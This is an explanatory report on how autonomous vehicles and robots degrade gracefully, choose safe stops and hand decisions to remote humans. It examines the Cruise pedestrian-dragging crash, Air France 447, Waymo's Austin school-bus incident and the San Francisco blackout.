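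Aniculaesei and colleagues programmed the mode changes as a state machine that a model checker can verify. A model checker searches every state a program can reach for one that breaks a rule. It can prove that the van is always in one of its four modes, as long as communication and sensor delays are negligible, but it cannot prove that the monitor has detected the obstacle or that the operator has chosen well.

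Aniculaesei and colleagues tried the system on a one-eighth-scale model and then on a full-size vehicle on a test track. Sunlight and the larger number of laser scanners produced false points, which the team had to filter out. The system then detected a static obstacle at speeds of 5 to 20 metres per second, as well as a translucent bag over the camera. But they write that the system requested the emergency stop 1 metre before impact. A vehicle that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 2.5 metres to stop even from 5 metres per second. They may mean that the vehicle came to rest 1 metre short of the obstacle. They report no success rates and plan a quantitative evaluation.

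The newest of the four designs changes which situations a machine may enter. Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, call it SAVE and tested it on a simulated ship. It works as follows:

1. Engineers divide the ODD into a list of situations, such as "few large vessels nearby, long time to collision".
2. From test data, they estimate how likely each situation is to lead to every other situation or to a failure.
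3. During the voyage, the software updates these probabilities and calculates whether the ship still meets its safety requirements.
4. If it doesn't, the software bars the situation that breaks a requirement by the widest margin and recalculates, repeating this until the ship meets the requirements or the software reaches a limit on barred situations.

In the simulation, avoiding a barred situation meant making an emergency stop. SAVE found a way to meet the requirements in 14 of 20 variants with disturbed conditions, while a fixed controller broke at least one requirement in all 20.

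The requirements were very weak, however. Over the next 50 situations, the chance of a near-collision had to be below 95%, and the chance of having too little time to react had to be below 99%. Suppose a ship in open water has a 10% chance at each step of entering a crowded crossing, where it is equally likely to have a near-collision or return to open water. Its chance of a near-collision over 50 steps is about 91%, which would meet the requirement. The results are evidence that the calculation works, but they don't show that the ship was safe.

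Barring the crossing in this example would reduce the calculated risk from 91% to zero because, in the model, a ship in a barred situation stays there forever and nothing further happens. The model therefore assumes that stopping is safe, but other ships may still be approaching. SAVE is also limited to the situations on its list. Vázquez and colleagues represented unforeseen conditions by changing the probabilities of moving between listed situations, so their test included no completely new kind of situation.

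| Design | What it changes | Test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colwell | The ODD held in the running software | Research vehicle | Proof of concept |
| Mut and colleagues | Top speed or following distance | Driving simulator | No collisions, but one slowed run missed its goal |
| Aniculaesei and colleagues | Driving mode and the operator's role | Scale model and test track | Obstacles and a covered camera triggered stop requests |
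| Vázquez and colleagues | The situations a ship may enter | Simplified simulation | 14 of 20 variants met the requirements |

These tests show that software can switch modes after a fault, but they provide little evidence of how often it would choose the right mode in ordinary traffic.

### What counts as a safe stop

Mut and colleagues propose that if no restricted ODD is safe enough, the car should stop in a minimal risk condition. Under J3016, the SAE International document that defines the levels of driving automation, this stopped state must be stable and reduce the risk of a crash when a vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip. A separate standard, ISO 23793-1 (2024), covers the minimal risk manoeuvre, the driving that brings the vehicle to that state. The distinction matters because a vehicle can cause harm while driving to a safe stopping place.

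The word "minimal" in J3016's term "minimal risk condition" is misleading. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible, and that safety is outside J3016's stated scope.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, has a more basic objection. In a post published by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, he argues that the term mixes up what a vehicle can achieve and what it ought to achieve. He would define two conditions. The attainable condition is the best the vehicle can reach given all its limitations, including those of its automated driving system. The expected condition is what a properly working driving system could reach with the same vehicle on the same road.

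Smith gives three examples of a car that stops in a lane of moving traffic. In the first, the driveshaft has broken, and in the second, a blizzard has blocked the road. No driving system could have reached the shoulder in either case, so stopping in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition. In the third, a collision with a deer has destroyed important sensors, and the car cannot tell whether its path to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, so the driving system has failed. The delivery van without its right-hand sensors has failed in the same way.

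Smith argues that without this distinction, the definition of level 4 becomes circular. At level 3, a human must be ready to take over, while at level 4 the driving system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. If that condition is whatever state the system can reach, a system that can only stop in its lane always reaches it and qualifies for level 4. Under Smith's proposal, a level 4 system would be expected to leave the traffic lane unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevented it. A developer could not lower this standard by leaving out a backup power supply.

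Smith acknowledges that his proposal would require engineers to decide which parts of the vehicle belong to the driving system. The answer is unclear for some parts, such as the brake actuator.

### In the lane, on the shoulder or slowly onwards

Smith would also rank stopping places from worst to best, starting with an active traffic lane, then a narrow shoulder, a wide shoulder, and finally a car park or the entrance of an emergency department. The better places are usually further away.

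Stopping in the lane needs the least equipment, since a vehicle with working brakes can do it almost blind. But it puts an obstacle in front of other drivers. Suppose a driver approaches at 30 metres per second, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. To avoid a stationary vehicle, the driver must notice it from this distance:

1.5 × 30 + 30² ÷ (2 × 5) = 135 metres

If the damaged vehicle keeps moving at 15 metres per second, the driver only has to slow to that speed. A gap of 45 metres is then enough:

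1.5 × 15 + 15² ÷ (2 × 5) = 45 metres

This supports Mut and colleagues' argument that continuing in a degraded mode can be safer than stopping in an unknown or dangerous place, a category in which they include the emergency lane. But the vehicle must be able to sense its surroundings and steer well enough for the whole drive. Reaching an exit 5 kilometres away at 15 metres per second takes about five and a half minutes. That may be reasonable with a weak brake, but it is a long time to rely on software that can't identify the fault.

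Stopping on the shoulder is often a compromise, because the vehicle has to cross into it safely but then no longer blocks a lane. On city streets without a shoulder, cars may have nowhere to pull over. When many of them stop at once, as robotaxis did during a San Francisco blackout, they can block the streets.

Other drivers may hit a stopped vehicle even if it is on the shoulder. US rules therefore require a truck driver to put out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within 10 minutes of stopping. One goes about 3 metres from the truck on the traffic side, one about 30 metres behind it, and one about 30 metres in front. A driverless truck has nobody to put them out, so pulling onto the shoulder was not enough for a legal stop.

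In 2023, Waymo and the truck developer Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) to allow flashing beacons on the cab instead. FMCSA (2024) refused. According to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026), the agency objected that the proposal lacked the monitoring controls needed to ensure safety on the highway. Aurora sued but dropped the case after receiving a temporary waiver. FMCSA's *Letter to Aurora Operations, Inc. Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) set an initial period of three months from 10 October 2025.

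A five-year exemption that lets level 4 trucks use warning beacons instead of warning triangles took effect on 7 October 2026. *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that the beacons must be on within five minutes of a stop, and that companies must report crashes within five days and submit annual reports.

A truck can switch on its beacons immediately, and no one has to walk along a freeway to set out warning triangles. But a beacon is attached to the truck, so a bend or hilltop that hides the truck may hide the beacon too, whereas a person can place a triangle further back. At 110 kilometres an hour, a triangle 30 metres behind the truck gives an approaching driver about one extra second of warning.

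The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, argued that Aurora's research did not cover the full range of curves, hills, weather and breakdowns. It also asked what would happen if the truck was on its side. FMCSA replied that triangles can fall over too, that an injured driver may never put them out, and that it had no data suggesting beacons fail more often.

However, there was little data that could have shown such a difference. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), the notice of Aurora's application, 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles in the first three months of the waiver, and their beacons were on for nearly 10 hours in total. Serious rear-end collisions with stopped trucks would have to be very common for one to happen in that time, so the reports that companies must now submit may provide the first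 useful evidence.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped with her underneath it, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to reach a minimal risk condition. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. Neither review covered safety-engineering practices, but Koopman combined their data into one timeline and drew his own safety lessons.

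The taxi and a human-driven Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light, with the taxi in the lane next to the kerb. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her, and its driver later fled.

| Time from the taxi's impact | Event |
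|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The woman steps onto the crossing while the taxi accelerates through 9 km/h |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the taxi's lane; the taxi has reached 22 km/h |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −2.0 s | The taxi loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 s | She enters the taxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The taxi's computer sends steering and braking commands at 31 km/h |
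| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h and records a side impact |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It begins to pull over |
| 3.8 s | Its left front wheel spins |
| 5.8 s | The software enters a degraded mode because of the wheel slip |
| 8.8 s | The taxi stops for good |

Nearly five seconds before it hit the woman, the taxi had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for collisions between other road users. Exponent also found that the taxi could have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Cruise employees called tracking a pedestrian through such an accident "unrealistic". Koopman replies that a robotaxi must anticipate dangerous situations that it didn't cause, and Exponent acknowledged that some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

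When the taxi did brake, it was for an unidentified object that it treated as a possible pedestrian. This was a good use of a cautious default, because the software could react without knowing what was in front of it. After the impact, however, the software chose its next action based on a specific but wrong diagnosis.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists the three errors that led the taxi to drive on. It lost track of the woman's location, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated its own position. Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024) reports that the taxi tried to get out of traffic because it had not detected that it was already in the kerb lane.

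The second error came partly from the position of the sensors. According to Exponent's review, quoted in The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian*, the laser scanners could detect only the woman's raised leg just before the impact, because the rest of her body was too close to the car. The leg was bent towards the neighbouring lane. The collision software recorded a side impact, and the car was programmed to pull over after a side impact.

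The taxi started moving again 0.05 seconds after it stopped. Remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected within 5 seconds of the impact and saw and heard what had happened in a short video, but the taxi was already pulling over by then. Its left-hand camera showed the woman's lower legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not identify or track them.

The manoeuvre ended early because the woman's body was holding back the left front wheel and made it spin. The software detected that the wheel speeds did not match the car's movement, as in the residual checks described earlier, and entered a degraded mode. It did not identify that someone was trapped. According to its description, the mode should have stopped the taxi immediately, but the taxi slowed gradually and took another 3 seconds to halt. If the software had not entered this mode, the taxi might have dragged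 her up to 30 metres.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault. In the terms of ISO 21448, the crash resulted from functional insufficiencies. The fallback worked as designed, but the designers had not planned for a pedestrian under the car whom the software could no longer detect. Cruise recalled the software in November 2023 because, according to NHTSA's summary, the collision detection system could make a car pull over when it should have remained stationary.

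By then, California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not told officials about the dragging when it met them on 3 October. The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state's Public Utilities Commission, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's briefings. Cruise had intended to let a video "speak for itself", but poor internet connections probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing it clearly, and nobody pointed out the dragging.

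### Choosing a stop from an uncertain diagnosis

The taxi pulled over, which would have been reasonable after a minor side collision but was a terrible response to what actually happened. Staying put would have been acceptable in both cases.

| What has happened | If the car stays put | If the car pulls over |
|---|---|---|
| A minor side collision | It blocks the lane for a while | It clears the lane |
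| Someone is under the car | It does not drag them | It drags them |

When a diagnosis is uncertain, a designer can compare the harm that each response would do under each explanation. Let p be the probability that someone is under the car, H the harm of dragging them and L the harm of blocking the lane when nobody is there. Staying put is the better choice if:

p × H > (1 − p) × L

If dragging a person is 1,000 times as harmful as blocking a slow city lane for a minute, the car should stay put whenever p is above about 0.1%, even if it is unlikely that anyone is trapped. When the car has just hit something that might be a pedestrian and can no longer detect that pedestrian, p is far higher than 0.1%.

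The threshold depends on the location. In a fast freeway lane, blocking traffic could kill someone, so L is much larger and the car might need stronger evidence before staying still. On a railway crossing, the car has to move. A fixed rule such as "always stay still after an impact" would prevent a repeat of the Cruise crash but could cause an accident elsewhere.

Better information can also change the decision. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved without at least an override from the remote assistance centre, because a pedestrian had recently been hit and the car had then lost track of them. His second paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), also lists waiting for remote confirmation as a way to have avoided the dragging. The street had a speed limit of 40 kilometres an hour and the contractors connected within 5 seconds, so the wait would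 probably have caused other drivers very little trouble.

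## Handing decisions to people

In the Cruise crash, remote staff connected too late to keep the taxi from pulling over. Whether a person can help a machine depends on what they can see, how long they have and who makes the final decision. These conditions differ for a driver who takes over on board, a person who drives from a distance, and a remote assistant who only answers questions.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | Time available | Final authority |
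|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover on board | The road itself and the instruments | Often seconds, at full speed | The person |
| Remote driving | Delayed video and vehicle data | Continuous, but every correction arrives late | The person, within limits set by software |
| Remote assistance | Camera views, a question and often a proposed plan | Usually seconds or longer, with the vehicle stopped or slow | The vehicle's software, at least on paper |

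### Taking over on board

Level 3 automation relies on a person who can take over quickly. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, with averages in single experiments ranging from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. At 25 metres per second, a car travels 68 metres in 2.7 seconds and 500 metres in 20, so a designer who plans for the average driver will leave many others too little time.

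Drivers also need time to steer steadily again after they take the wheel. In *Transition to Manual*, a simulator experiment by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), this took 35 to 40 seconds. The automation therefore has to keep driving for a while after it detects a problem, which is hard if the problem lies in its own perception.

Air France flight 447 is the best-known case of an abrupt handover. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The speed readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight-control computers switched from their normal control law to a simpler one. The simpler law lacked the normal law's protection against a pilot stalling the aircraft, because that protection requires reliable air data.

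This was the graceful degradation the designers had planned, but it left the crew to diagnose a fault while flying an aircraft that was now easier to stall. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the startled pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The false speed readings lasted about a minute at most, yet the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

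The stall warning made the diagnosis harder. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots (110 kilometres an hour), because the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid below that speed. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed rose and the warning came back.

Other crews had kept control after the same icing, so the handover did not make the crash inevitable. But the aircraft had been flying steadily, and the procedure for unreliable airspeed was to hold a set pitch and thrust while working out which readings to trust. In principle, software could have held those settings for a minute while the crew checked the readings. Where a safe default like this exists, a system can maintain it and hand over the diagnosis before it hands over control.

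### Driving from a distance

A remote driver sees the road late, and the vehicle receives each command late. If the video takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, the driver reacts in 1 second and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return, the vehicle travels this far before it starts to brake:

v × (0.3 + 1 + 0.1) = 1.4v

At 25 metres per second, a vehicle travels 35 metres before a remote driver responds, 10 more than with the same driver on board. At 4.5 metres per second it travels 6.3 metres, and the network delay accounts for only 1.8 of them.

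In February 2026 US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Most rule out remote driving. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that Aurora designed its trucks not to allow remote control of the steering, brakes or accelerator. Tesla is the exception, and its letter says that remote operators may take direct control as a last resort, for example to move a robotaxi out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. They can take over only at 2 miles an hour or less, and the software then limits them to 10 miles an hour (4.5 metres per second). The software also checks the connection quality and the vehicle's health before it accepts commands.

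These limits deal fairly well with the delay, but they don't help with hazards the operator can't see. The Cruise taxi was moving slowly when it dragged the pedestrian, and a remote driver relying on cameras that didn't show her could have made the same mistake.

Waymo writes that it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close to it. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles an hour, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo said in a February 2026 letter that nobody had yet used this tool outside training.

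### Answering a vehicle's questions

In remote assistance, the vehicle keeps driving itself and a person supplies information or advice. Motional's robotaxi, for instance, stops when it encounters unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area and sends remote agents a description of the situation and a proposed plan. An agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The car checks its surroundings again before it moves.

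The staff see different things at different companies. Motional's agents get data from the exterior cameras and sensors but nothing from the cabin. Zoox's agents see and hear what the vehicle's sensors pick up and can also see its planned next move, which should make a misunderstanding easier to spot. May Mobility's agents can relax a restriction as well as add information, because they can approve a choice that takes the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour.

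Waymo's cars often send a question to a human agent and keep working on it while they wait. Waymo writes that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, and that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. This is a sensible use of the waiting time, but it makes the number of requests a poor measure of how much the cars depend on people.

### When a robot should ask

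A robot that asks too seldom makes avoidable mistakes, and one that asks too often is hardly autonomous. KnowNo, a method from Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, sets the balance with conformal prediction, which uses the same ranking idea as the calibrated alarm thresholds described earlier. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
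2. The model answers its own multiple-choice question. The probability it gives to each letter becomes that option's score, f(x)_y.
3. The software keeps every option whose score reaches a calibrated threshold: C(x) = {y : f(x)_y ≥ 1 − q̂}.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

To find q̂, the researchers label the correct option in a few hundred example scenarios, subtract that option's score from 1 in each, and sort the results from lowest to highest. With 400 examples and a target success rate of 85%, q̂ is the 341st value, because 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341.

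Suppose that value is 0.8, so an option needs a score of at least 0.2. Someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both stay in the set and the robot asks. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the scores might be 0.92 and 0.03, and the robot would go ahead.

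The robot is guaranteed to succeed in at least 85% of new scenarios, counting those where a person helps. This is an average, so the robot can still do badly in one rare kind of scenario. As with the alarm thresholds, a particular calibration set can turn out worse than average, so Ren and colleagues calibrated more strictly to make the target hold with 99% probability for the set they used. With 400 examples, this means aiming for about 89% to be 99% sure of at least 85%.

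Tasks with several steps need a further change, because each action affects what the robot sees next. KnowNo gives each example task the lowest score that any of its correct steps received, then calibrates on those scores so that the guarantee covers the complete task.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on real robots. They compared it with Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence reaches a chosen level. They tuned Simple Set to produce equally good plans.

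| Test and target | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Help requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, 75% | No help | 41% | 38% | – |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Kitchen tasks, 85% | No help | 62% | 51% | – |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |

KnowNo reached the planning targets with less help than Simple Set, but in the sorting test it still asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. The guarantee doesn't require a good model, because a poor one produces larger sets. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain letters, the method still met the target in the kitchen scenarios but asked for help in 86% of them.

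The guarantee depends on the robot being able to carry out whatever the plan says, and in the kitchen tasks the robot sometimes couldn't. The plan was right in 87% of tasks, but the robot completed only 76%, below the 85% target.

Like the alarm thresholds, KnowNo needs calibration data that match real use. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) explains that this is difficult for robots because their decisions depend on one another, their surroundings change, and people supply correct answers only occasionally. Surprises are likely to fall outside the calibration data, so KnowNo is better suited to ambiguous instructions than to unforeseen events.

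The method also assumes that the person answers correctly. If the set contains the right option in a share c of cases, the robot asks in a share h, and the person is wrong in a share e of the requests, the success rate could fall as low as:

c − h × e

With the kitchen figures and a person who is wrong one time in ten, this is 0.87 − 0.67 × 0.1 ≈ 80%. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered trial in which people were more accurate when given conformal sets than when given fixed-size sets with the same coverage. That is encouraging, but a designer can't use it to predict how often a tired operator will choose wrongly, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that researchers still lack a deep understanding of how people use such sets.

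### Asking less and asking better

Much of the later research tries to reduce unnecessary questions. *Introspective Planning* (2024) reports that KnowNo sometimes acted when it should have asked and sometimes asked needlessly. To address both problems, it has the model explain its reasoning before the calibration step. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) puts a separate limit on how often the robot may ask.

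*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trained the language model itself to produce smaller sets. In a simple grid world with six possible actions, an ordinarily fine-tuned model needed help at 12.7% of steps to meet a 95% target. The CoFineLLM model needed help at 9.7%, and the share of missions planned without any help rose from 41% to 50%. It also stayed above the target in 80 missions with a new grid and new objects, where the guarantee no longer applied. But these missions were the same four types as in training, so the change was fairly mild.

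*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. The robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model then compares these descriptions with the instruction and may answer "none of the above". If one movement remains in the conformal set, the robot performs it. If the set has several entries, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to guide its arm and learns from the correction.

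It is useful to distinguish a robot that doesn't know what to do from one that knows but can't do it, because asking a question can't help the second. In a test with a cup and two bins, Yuan and colleagues' method required people to step in for 6% of the robot's time steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to intervene, and 16% when disagreement between several copies of the controller triggered the request. But they counted a spoken question as a single time step, so their method appears to need less human effort than it would if answering took as long as steering the arm.

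### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, just before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, sent an appropriate query but received an incorrect answer. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

A school bus had stopped to pick up children on a road with no central barrier, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

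Four human drivers passed the bus after the car stopped and before the agent answered, and one more followed the car. It was daylight, the weather was clear, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet published a probable cause, and it does not explain in its account why the agent answered as they did.

The car responded correctly at first, but the answer it received overrode that response. This happened a month after Waymo told NHTSA that all the affected cars had received new software for stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency opened a query into that recall, covering 2,895 vehicles, in November 2026.

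### Which advice a vehicle can reject

All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Markey's office, argues that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances.

It does, but the assurance is more believable for some kinds of advice than for others. If an agent suggests a path, the car can compare it with what its sensors detect. Waymo has published a video of a car waiting to follow a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. An answer about what a scene means is harder to check, because the car asks when it is unsure and so may have nothing reliable to compare the answer with. A collision check doesn't help either, for the same reason as in the earlier school-bus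 cases.

The car can still weigh the answer against its own evidence. Suppose it is 90% sure that the bus's signals are active, and agents get such questions wrong 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is:

(0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 16%

If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should move only when the probability that the bus is loading is below about 1%. One "No" from a very reliable agent does not bring it that low. A second, independent "No" would reduce it to 0.4%, but two people looking at the same unclear picture may well make the same mistake.

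A simpler rule would let one agent's answer make the car more cautious but not less. An agent could tell a moving car to stop, but a car that had stopped for a possible school bus would need a second opinion before moving, unless its cameras showed that the arms had folded. Some cars would wait too long, but at a school bus that does little harm.

The companies seem better prepared for a missing answer than for a wrong one. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if nobody responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Motional's and Nuro's vehicles bring themselves to a safe state if the connection fails. These measures would not have helped in Austin, where the connection worked but the person who replied gave the wrong answer.

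### Delay and staffing

The companies gave Markey very different amounts of detail. The delays in the table are for data travelling one way and do not include the time a person needs to look and decide.

| Company | One-way delay | Location of staff | Typical shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Texas, Pennsylvania | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms | Michigan | 7 hours 45 minutes |
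| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Nevada | Not disclosed |
| Nuro | 200 ms | United States | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Texas, California | 7.5 hours of active work |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 9 hours |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 ms | United States | Not disclosed |

Markey's office treats the spread as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has established such a limit for remote assistance. When a stopped car sends an agent a question, a few tenths of a second probably matter little compared with the seconds the agent takes to answer. Delay also probably did not cause the Austin error, since the car had been stopped long enough for four other vehicles to pass the bus.

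The office also criticises Waymo for employing about half of its agents in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replies that it trains them in US road rules and that a US-based team handles collisions and other complex events. The agent in the Austin case was in Michigan, so moving all the work to the US would not by itself prevent such mistakes.

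Working conditions may matter more. May Mobility gives its agents a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's agents work 12-hour day or night shifts with three or four days off in between. Waymo retrains its agents every six months, and those who make a mistake lose certification until they have had further training. Waymo also judges agents on correctness and handling time. Measuring speed is understandable when vehicles are waiting, but it could encourage agents to answer before looking properly. Agents also need to be allowed to answer "I can't tell", and the letters do not mention that option.

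None of the companies disclosed how often its staff intervene. Waymo argues that the number of requests is not a meaningful measure, which is fair because its cars resolve many of them without help. The number of answers the cars acted on and the share of those that were wrong would be far more informative. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week. If its cars acted on one answer per 1,000 miles and 99.9% of those answers were right, they would still act on about four wrong ones a week.

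Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. This ratio can work as long as only a few cars need help at once.

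## When many machines need help at once

A power cut can cause hundreds of robotaxis to request help from their remote agents within the same hour. Each car may then stop and wait for an answer, as its designers intended, while the fleet as a whole blocks the streets.

### Borrowing capacity near the limit

David Woods's theory of graceful extensibility tries to explain why some systems cope with such surges and others collapse. It assumes that resources are always finite and that conditions keep changing. Every unit, whether a computer, a team or a company, can therefore respond to only a limited range of events, and sooner or later something will happen outside that range. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, calls a unit's remaining ability to respond its "capacity for manoeuvre". Each event uses up some of this capacity, and the unit is saturated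 when responding to current demands has used it all.

Woods calls a system brittle if its performance collapses quickly once events push it past its limits. Graceful extensibility is the opposite, the ability to extend capacity when surprises challenge those limits. Suppose a hospital's emergency department can treat 20 patients at a time and a bus crash brings in 30 more. Sending people with minor injuries home is graceful degradation, and it frees a few beds. The rest of the extra capacity has to come from elsewhere, such as off-duty nurses, other wards or a hospital across town.

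No unit can keep enough in reserve for every event, so the survival of a unit near saturation depends on its neighbours. They can lend capacity, or they can make things worse through what Woods calls working at cross-purposes. For example, a hospital ward that refuses patients from the emergency department to protect its own staffing is acting sensibly from its own point of view, but it pushes the department closer to collapse.

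The theory consists of general statements, and capacity for manoeuvre is hard to measure in most organisations. Woods proposes comparing the remaining capacity with what current and upcoming demands will need. A remote assistance centre is one of the easier places to try this, because its managers can count agents and requests.

### Coping silently, then collapsing

Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, describe a pattern they call decompensation. As disturbances build up, the system at first compensates so well that nobody notices a problem. Then it exhausts its capacity to adapt and fails suddenly.

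For example, ice may slowly build up on one wing of an aircraft while the autopilot holds the wings level using the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that control roll. If the autopilot can move the ailerons by up to 20 degrees, it may use 5 degrees, then 10, then 15, while the aircraft keeps flying straight. When it reaches 20 degrees and the ice keeps growing, the aircraft rolls, and the pilots take over an aircraft that is already at the limit of its controls. A display of how far the autopilot had moved the ailerons would have warned them while the aircraft was still flying straight.

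According to Woods, anticipation reduces this risk because an organisation that waits for performance to drop before responding will be too slow to keep up with events.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation helped black out nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

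The cars could recognise dark traffic lights, and their software treated such junctions as four-way stops. But a car sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, says the company introduced these confirmations out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. The fleet had since grown too large for them. This resembles another of Woods's patterns, getting stuck in outdated approaches, where past success hides a change in conditions.

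The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments as well. Together the two filings give this sequence:

| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo's cars begin to detect dark traffic lights | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | City |
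| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual volume, and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes | City |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later | City |
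| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the withdrawal of its cars | Waymo |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about robotaxis | City |

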